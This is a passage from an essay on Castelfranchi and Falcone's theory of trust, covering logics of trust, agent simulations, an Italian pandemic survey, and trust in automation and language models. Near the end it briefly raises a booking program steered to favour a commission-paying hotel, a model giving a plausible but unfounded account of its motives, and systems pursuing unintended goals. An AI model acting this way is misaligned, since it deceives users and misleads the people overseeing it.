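The input numbers are not entirely clear either. Castelfranchi and Falcone say that the strength of a belief expresses both the probability of the fact and the trustor's trust in the belief itself. A persistence of 0.5 could therefore mean that Marco has abandoned half of the many errands he has run, or that Elena has never seen him run one. In the second case she should probably ask around before deciding. Castelfranchi and Falcone recommend collecting evidence about a trustee until gathering more is no longer worthwhile,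 but Elena can't tell from 0.5 alone whether she has reached that point.

High trust is not enough for a decision, because the trustor must also accept the remaining risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone add a threshold of "acceptable damage", which can rule out a choice however unlikely the damage is and however large the reward. Suppose the firm gains €1,000 if the contract arrives and loses €10,000 if it goes missing, and Elena is 99% sure that it will arrive. Sending it would earn the firm €890 on average (0.99 × €1,000 − 0.01 × €10,000). But if she refuses to risk more than €5,000, she keeps the contract, and she would do so even if she were 99.99% sure. Ordinary expected-utility theory can describe a person who dislikes risk, but not one who would refuse at any odds short of certainty. The 2000 paper describes the threshold only in words and cites a 1999 paper for the equation.

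The threshold helps distinguish two kinds of overconfidence. Elena may think Marco more reliable than he is, or she may judge him correctly but take too great a risk on him. More information about Marco would help only with the first mistake, because the threshold describes Elena's attitude to risk rather than anything about Marco. For the same reason, the threshold does not answer Williamson.

### When the factors go together

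Castelfranchi and Falcone state that they assume the four factors to be independent, but their theory gives reasons to doubt this. They write that a trustor who believes in an agent's powers also expects it to create opportunities and deal with obstacles, which links ability to opportunity. Self-confidence, which the formula omits, plausibly links ability to persistence, because people often give up on a job they think they can't do.

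The error can be large enough to change a decision. Suppose that of ten colleagues like Marco, eight are able to make the trip and five would persist. If the two qualities are unrelated, about four of the ten have both, which matches the formula's 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If only able colleagues persist, five have both, and the figure is 0.5. If both of the colleagues who are not able would persist, only three have both, and it is 0.3. With opportunity at 0.9 and intention at 0.8, the degree of trust is 0.288 in the first case, 0.36 in the second and 0.216 in the third. If Elena requires at least 0.3, she should send Marco in the second case, but the formula gives 0.288, which is below her threshold.

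Elena can correct the calculation by asking how likely Marco is to persist *if he is able*. When only able people persist, the answer is five out of eight, or 0.625, and 0.8 × 0.625 gives the correct 0.5. But she then has to know how the factors are related, which is harder than rating each one separately.

### Logics of trust

Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019) made a more basic criticism in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*. They wrote that the theory offers intuitive definitions but "lacks rigorous semantics", meaning that it does not state the exact mathematical conditions under which "Elena trusts Marco" is true in a model. They acknowledged that others had already formalised the theory in modal logic, the logic of operators such as "believes that" and "after this action", but without numbers or automatic checking.

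One of these attempts came from the French project ForTrust. Herzig explained that there was no agreed definition of trust and that the project would start from Castelfranchi's theory as one of the best established. In *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, with Castelfranchi among them, reduced trust to four conditions. Elena trusts a bookseller to send her a book if:

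- she has the goal of owning the book, so she prefers futures in which she eventually has it;
- she believes that the bookseller is able to send it;
- she believes that she will have the book after any possible way of sending it;
- she believes that the bookseller intends to send it, which means preferring to do so now.

They called this occurrent trust because it concerns an action here and now. They added dispositional trust for when Elena doesn't want a book today but might want one later, and believes the bookseller would send it under the right conditions, such as payment. They then proved that dispositional trust becomes occurrent trust once she has the goal and believes the conditions hold.

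The third condition is too strict. Parcels get lost, so Elena can't reasonably believe that every way of sending the book will succeed, and by this definition she doesn't trust the bookseller. Yet Castelfranchi and Falcone insist that trust is never certainty. Herzig and colleagues mention a weaker condition, which only requires that sending the book make success more likely, but leave it out for simplicity. They also left the semantics and axioms of their combined operators to future work, so this first version did not fully answer the charge of imprecision. *A logic of trust and reputation* (2010) revisited the definition in a logic of time, action, beliefs and choices. In *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust*, Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini distinguished plausible from certain beliefs and defined comparative trust, which allows for hesitation.

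Huang and colleagues instead put probabilities into the logic. They model agents as players in a game of chance, give each player goals and an intention, and let each player hold probabilistic beliefs about what the others want. For a claim that A trusts B "at least" to some degree, they define:

- **Competence trust:** for each situation A might be in, take the intention open to B that makes the task most likely to succeed. Average these probabilities according to how likely A thinks each situation is.
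- **Disposition trust:** do the same with the intentions B might really form, and take the one that makes success *least* likely.
- **Strong dependence:** B can control whether the task becomes as likely as A requires.
- **Weak dependence:** A expects a better result from B's choice of intention than from any change in its own.

Their example is an investment game. Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If she invests her money with him, he turns the $15 into $40 and then either shares it equally or keeps everything. Bob is either an "investor", who cares about long-term profit, or an "opportunist", who always keeps the money, and Alice thinks the two are equally likely. Alice is either "active", and invests nine times out of ten, or "passive", and invests three times out of ten. If Bob is an investor, he shares when he is more than 70% sure that Alice is active. He starts out two-thirds sure, and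 her investment raises this to 6/7, so he shares.

After Alice invests, her competence trust is 1, because either type of Bob could share. Her disposition trust is 1/2, because only the investor type will. But she puts the probability that he will share at only 3/8, because she underestimates investors, thinking they share three times out of four.

Alice therefore trusts Bob's willingness more than she believes in it, because the definition of disposition trust uses the intentions Bob would really form, which she cannot observe. Huang and colleagues recognise the difficulty and describe an alternative based on Alice's own expectations, which would give 3/8 here. They kept the first definition to avoid modelling one agent's expectations about another's expectations.

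Their definition of strong dependence also departs from Castelfranchi's, as it omits whether A could get the same result by changing its own intention. Someone who could restart a server but has no plan to do so may therefore count as strongly dependent on a colleague. A non-probabilistic alternative in the same paper does take A's options into account.

### What a computer can check

Huang and colleagues wanted a program that could check whether a statement about trust is true in a given model. They proved that no algorithm can do this for every model and statement in their logic. An agent's beliefs depend on everything it has observed, so if the interaction can go on forever, there may be infinitely many states of belief to examine. Their proof shows that a general checker would also solve a problem about probabilistic automata (simple machines that change state at random) that was already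 known to be unsolvable by any algorithm. The result holds even for statements about a single agent's beliefs.

Restrictions make checking possible. If a statement covers only a fixed number of future steps, the program has finitely many histories to check, though the time required can grow exponentially. It could check Alice's trust after two more rounds of the game, but not whether her trust will *always* stay above one half. Another restricted version allows such long-run claims about one agent's trust if the model satisfies a strict stability condition. A third can be checked quickly, but it covers only complete trust, with probability 1, in facts that remain true once they become true. Huang and colleagues left building the checker to later work.

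### What the formal versions keep

| Part of the theory | 2000 formula | Herzig and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | A factor | The trustee can perform the action | Best result open to the trustee |
| Willingness | A factor | The trustee prefers to act now | Worst result among likely intentions |
| Persistence | A factor | Left out | Assumed while computing trust |
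| Circumstances | A factor | The action must bring about the goal | Probabilities in the game |
| Dependence | Left out | Left out | Defined separately |
| Self-confidence | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Degrees | A number | None | A probability |

None of them has a separate entry for the fulfilment belief. The formula's result comes close to it, as does the 3/8 in Alice's case, although Huang and colleagues say they do not consider this belief. Their treatment of persistence is a bigger drawback for someone in Elena's position, because they assume while computing trust that agents keep their current intentions, and Marco's problem is that he doesn't. However, they attach probabilities to whole histories, so a modeller can represent ability and persistence as correlated rather than having to assume they are independent.

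A theory can have exact semantics and still explain less about trust. Costantini and Pitoni's *A Trust Extension of L-DINF for Explainable Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2026) adds trust to an existing logic of agents' beliefs and actions. Each agent receives one of five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and thresholds determine whether it may act alone, must leave the action to another agent or may not proceed. The logic takes this level as given and uses the same level for all of an agent's actions, although the thresholds vary by action. If Marco and Sara are both rated "medium", Elena cannot tell from the rating which of them needs a phone call and which needs a car.

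This is a good reason to begin with an informal theory. Comparing each later version with the seven beliefs shows what it omits. The beliefs can also settle a disagreement between formal versions. If trust consists of the trustor's own beliefs, Alice's trust in Bob's willingness should be 3/8, because the 1/2 depends on facts about Bob that she doesn't know. But the informal theory doesn't settle what Elena's 0.5 means, and Castelfranchi and Falcone multiplied numbers like it without deciding whether they measured Marco's reliability or Elena's ignorance of it.

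## Trust in people, automation and AI systems that learn

The seven beliefs and the formula describe how a trustor might reason, but they do not show that anyone reasons this way or benefits from it. Castelfranchi's group has looked for evidence partly in simulations. *Trust*, an overview from his institute, describes giving artificial agents "cognitive and social minds" and then running multi-agent experiments on how they interact.

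### Judging strangers by category

Passengers trust a bus driver they have never met because they trust bus drivers in general. In *From Manifesta to Krypta* (2011), Falcone, Piunti and colleagues, including Castelfranchi, simulated this kind of trust. In each of 200 rounds, a simulated trustor picked one of 100 simulated doctors for a medical task. Every doctor belonged to a professional category, such as dentist or surgeon, and to a category of temperament, such as careful or distracted. The trustor could see these categories, but not the doctor's exact skills. Its score was its result divided by the best result any of the 100 doctors could have achieved.

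The table gives the average scores for a dental operation, first in neutral conditions and then in conditions that could raise or lower a doctor's result by up to 20%.

| What the trustor uses | Neutral conditions | Variable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Its past results with each doctor | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Categories | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Categories and past results | 0.98 | 0.86 |
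| Categories and current conditions | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The trustor that used only past results tried every doctor once before settling on the best, which took 100 rounds. It averaged 0.52 in those rounds, about as well as random choice, and 1 in the remaining 100, for an overall average of 0.76. The trustor that also used categories tried only the most suitable dentists and found the best one in about 25 rounds. Once both had finished exploring, they did equally well, so the gap between their averages depends on the length of the simulation. It was 0.22 over 200 rounds and would shrink to about 0.04 over 1,000. The advantage of using categories was also smaller when the task did not require a specialist. For an infection, the trustor that used both categories and past results explored for 75 rounds and scored 0.92, against 0.84 for the one that used only past results.

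Categories could be expected to help in this simulation, because the signs never mislead, the trustors know all the categories in advance, and the program computes each doctor's result from the same features that define the categories. Falcone and colleagues chose the values of those features themselves, without medical data, and they call the statistical model behind their comparison "naive". In *Facing Openness with Socio-Cognitive Trust and Categories*, Venanzi and colleagues removed one of these advantages by making the agents learn how visible signs relate to ability.

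When conditions changed results by at most 5%, the trustor that ignored conditions unexpectedly scored higher (0.97) than the one with all three kinds of information (0.93). Falcone and colleagues suggest that the latter gave conditions too much influence. The designers had set the weights by hand, so this counts against their choice of weights more than against the theory.

The simulation does not test the formula from 2000 either, because its trustors combine their beliefs in a fuzzy cognitive map, a network that adds up weighted influences, whereas the formula multiplies them. Under the formula, the degree of trust in a doctor who has no intention of operating is zero, however skilled he is, while in a sum enough skill can make up for the missing intention.

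### Trust in the Italian authorities during the pandemic

For *All We Need Is Trust* (2020), Falcone, Colì and colleagues, again including Castelfranchi, surveyed 4,260 Italians online. The survey ran from 9 to 14 March 2020, when COVID-19 was spreading fast and the government was closing restaurants and most shops. Its 57 questions followed the theory, with separate questions about the authorities' competence and their intentions.

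Seventy-five percent of respondents had high or very high trust in how the authorities were handling the emergency. Three months earlier, only 22% of a representative sample had said they trusted the state. The questions were different, and the new sample was not representative, because the researchers used snowball sampling, in which participants recruit others. Almost three quarters had a university degree. But the rise seems real. A representative poll a few days later found that 71% trusted the government. In *How and why is the COVID-19 crisis impacting trust in institutions?*, Cavazza, Russo and colleagues (2022) surveyed a panel of 1,192 Italians in mid-2019 and April 2020, and found that trust in parliament, the parties, the courts and the police had increased.

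Falcone and colleagues then calculated which answers were associated with trust in the authorities. Belief in their competence had the strongest association (a standardised coefficient of 0.31, where 0 means none), followed by belief in the adequacy of the measures (0.17), the reliability of official information (0.15) and the intention to contain the virus (0.14). The discomfort people suffered from the restrictions was not associated with trust. Together, the 22 factors in the analysis accounted for 64% of the variation in trust.

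A finding that competence and intentions were unrelated to trust would have counted against the model, but it was unlikely because people who approve of a government tend to rate it well on everything. Falcone and colleagues say they were not trying to validate the theory.

Their explanation also reverses the theory's usual order, in which a trustor trusts someone because of the good qualities they see in them. Falcone and colleagues suggest that Italians had to trust the authorities because they had nobody else to turn to, and then credited them with the competence and goodwill that would justify that trust. They call this interpretation tentative, and a survey taken at one time cannot confirm it, because both orders produce the same correlations. The interpretation also relies on dependence, which the 2000 formula leaves out, and they report no question about whether people felt they had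 a choice. The panel study offers some indirect support. Cavazza and colleagues found that trust in the European Union and the United Nations fell over the same period, so people had not become more trusting of everyone. In the March survey, hardly anyone thought an international body should lead the response.

If trust is a product, as in the formula, belief in the authorities' competence should strongly affect trust among people who think the authorities' intentions are good and barely affect it among people who think they are bad. Falcone and colleagues could have tested this more specific prediction with the answers they collected, but the published analysis adds the factors together, so it cannot show whether the prediction holds. A simpler test might be to offer people in a laboratory two helpers with the same chance of success, one unreliable and the other facing obstacles, and see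 whether they prefer one. Castelfranchi and Falcone relied on such a preference in their argument against Williamson, but neither the simulation nor the survey tested for it.

### Trust in automation

Researchers on trust in automation start from the practical problem that people rely on machines too much or too little. In an influential 2004 review, the engineers John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. People base this trust on what the machine does (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose). Performance resembles Castelfranchi and Falcone's competence belief, and purpose plays a role in trusting machines similar to that of willingness in trusting people. Neither side necessarily borrowed from the other, since psychologists had long distinguished ability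 from goodwill.

Lee and See put more emphasis on calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. If a booking program finds the cheapest fare seven times in ten and Elena thinks it does so nine times in ten, she trusts it too much. Castelfranchi and Falcone describe the consequences of trusting too much and too little. An overconfident trustor checks too little and leaves choices to a trustee that cannot make them well, while an overcautious one wastes time on checks and specifies the task in such detail that the trustee cannot use its own knowledge.

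However, they don't provide a way to measure the mismatch. Their formula makes this harder because only a success rate can be compared with the program's record, and a low rating in the formula may only reflect Elena's ignorance.

### Trusting a language model or only relying on it

For Castelfranchi and Falcone, a trustee need not have a mind. They also allow that trust can be rational when it comes only from repeated experience, without any understanding of how the trustee works. On this view, Elena can rationally trust a language model (a learned system that produces text) to look up trains if it has done so correctly many times.

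In a later text, quoted in Durante's *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?* (2010), they ask for more, writing that trust "is not simply a prediction" and must rest on qualities of the trustee. In *From Manifesta to Krypta*, Falcone and colleagues say that a trustor needs a theory of the trustee's mind or, if the trustee is a simple tool, of how it functions. A language model fits neither case well, because Elena cannot follow its workings as she could those of a simple tool, and she would be guessing about its mind.

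She can still treat willingness and persistence as patterns in what the model does. Suppose it fails at 30 of 100 bookings. It refuses some requests, loses track of her deadline halfway through others, and has no access to the ticket site for the rest. She might reword the requests it refuses, split the task into steps so that it keeps track of the deadline, and give it access to the site. This preserves the main practical benefit of separating the beliefs without any claim about what the model wants. The categories can be hard to tell apart, though, because a model that says it cannot help may be refusing or may really be unable to.

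Past performance is also less informative about software than about people. Durante quotes Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, who point out that a program can modify itself many times in the time it takes to have one conversation with a human. They would prefer such agents to be "boringly predictable", with limits on neural networks and with decision processes that people can inspect. Elena has a similar problem if the supplier updates the model overnight.

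Some philosophers would say that Elena relies on the model but doesn't trust it. Durante sets out and rejects arguments that trust is a response to someone's motives and belongs with blame, betrayal and repentance, none of which applies to a machine. He replies that trust is a way of dealing with what we can't fully control, and that it disappears if the other party becomes completely predictable. In one of his examples, a producer hires a band. She can sign a contract that compensates her if they don't play, or have them mime to a recording so that nothing can go wrong. But if she wants to show that they are great live performers, she has to trust them. A language model that must find its own way to a goal is more like the live band than the recording.

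Durante also proposes substitutes for the missing emotions. A public record of a machine's failures, kept by a third party, could replace repentance, and a success rating could replace fear of punishment, since a machine whose rating falls is less likely to be allowed to act. These are sensible ways to manage machines, but they don't give a machine a reason to be loyal. A falling rating may lead Elena to choose another model, but it changes the original model's behavior only if its developers use the rating in training.

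Part of this dispute is about the word "trust", which Castelfranchi and Falcone apply even where betrayal is impossible. The practical question is whether a trustee that behaves well in ordinary cases will still do so when it could gain by behaving badly. Knowing a friend's motives helps to answer that question in a way that a long record of correct train times does not.

Castelfranchi has a reply to the charge that his approach treats machines as people. According to undated student notes on one of his lectures, cartabinaria's *Lesson 1_Castelfranchi*, he argued that AI researchers "de-anthropomorphize" concepts such as intention, making them abstract and exact enough to apply beyond humans. He saw this as part of what makes AI a science that explains minds by building them, and he complained that AI had come to serve business instead. His reply answers anyone who defines willingness as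 exclusively human, but it does not show that a particular language model has any.

In the same lecture, he asked about the motives of the people behind the machine. He expected a "hybrid" society in which programs often decide for us, and he asked whether they would decide for our good or merely in our place. Elena's belief that the booking program is willing would then be partly about its supplier, who may have it choose the hotel that pays the supplier a commission over the one that suits her. This is close to Lee and See's "purpose", and it gives the belief a clear meaning for a commercial language model. But Castelfranchi dismissed as science fiction the idea that agents would govern in their own interest, so his question does not cover a trained system that pursues a goal nobody intended.

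He also wanted programs to explain the reasons and motives for their actions instead of showing their algorithms, and he thought this required a cognitive model. The museum robots could do this by citing goals their programmers had written. A language model can also write a convincing account of its motives, but the account is not evidence that those motives produced the action.

### Can a language model trust?

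Castelfranchi and Falcone are stricter about the trustor, which must have goals and beliefs. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2025) examines the easier problem of whether language models can recognise trust between people and plan how to win it. Emiliano Lorini, a co-author of the paper, had earlier helped to formalise Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory in logic.

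They gave four models a summary of trust that drew on the theory and emphasised willingness, competence and safety (confidence that the other person will do no harm). The models then read five conversations between a professor and Alex, a prospective doctoral student. Alex makes a promising start, misses two deadlines without asking for help, and finally leaves for a job in industry. After each conversation, the models had to identify both people's goals, assess the trust between them and suggest how to improve it.

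Debnath and colleagues scored the replies from 0 to 3 by how well they matched the first author's answers, and published scores for two of the conversations. In the first, all four models got full marks for the goals, and GPT-4o got full marks for everything except willingness. In the conversation after the missed deadlines, three of the four got full marks for judging the level of trust, which was low, but GPT-4o scored only 1 on safety. It also attributed to the professor advice about methods that he never gave.

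In a second test, the models played a supervisor or a student trying to win the other's trust. As the supervisor, GPT-4o proposed sharing recent papers, arranging a video call and introducing the student to others in the group. No real student or supervisor responded to these ideas, so the test shows that the model can write a reasonable plan, but not that the plan would create trust.

One person's answers are a weak standard, and some of the conversations make the task easy. For example, the professor tells Alex outright that trust is built on results. Debnath and colleagues also did not run the models without the summary of the theory, so it is unclear whether the theory helped. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

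None of the models had to trust anyone, either. Researchers could test how a language model does this by having it choose among the doctors in the 2011 simulation, with some equally likely to succeed but for different reasons. If the model sent reminders to a skilled doctor whose attention tends to drift, and found better equipment for a reliable doctor in a badly equipped clinic, it would be using Castelfranchi and Falcone's distinctions, though they would still want to know whether it had goals and beliefs of its own.
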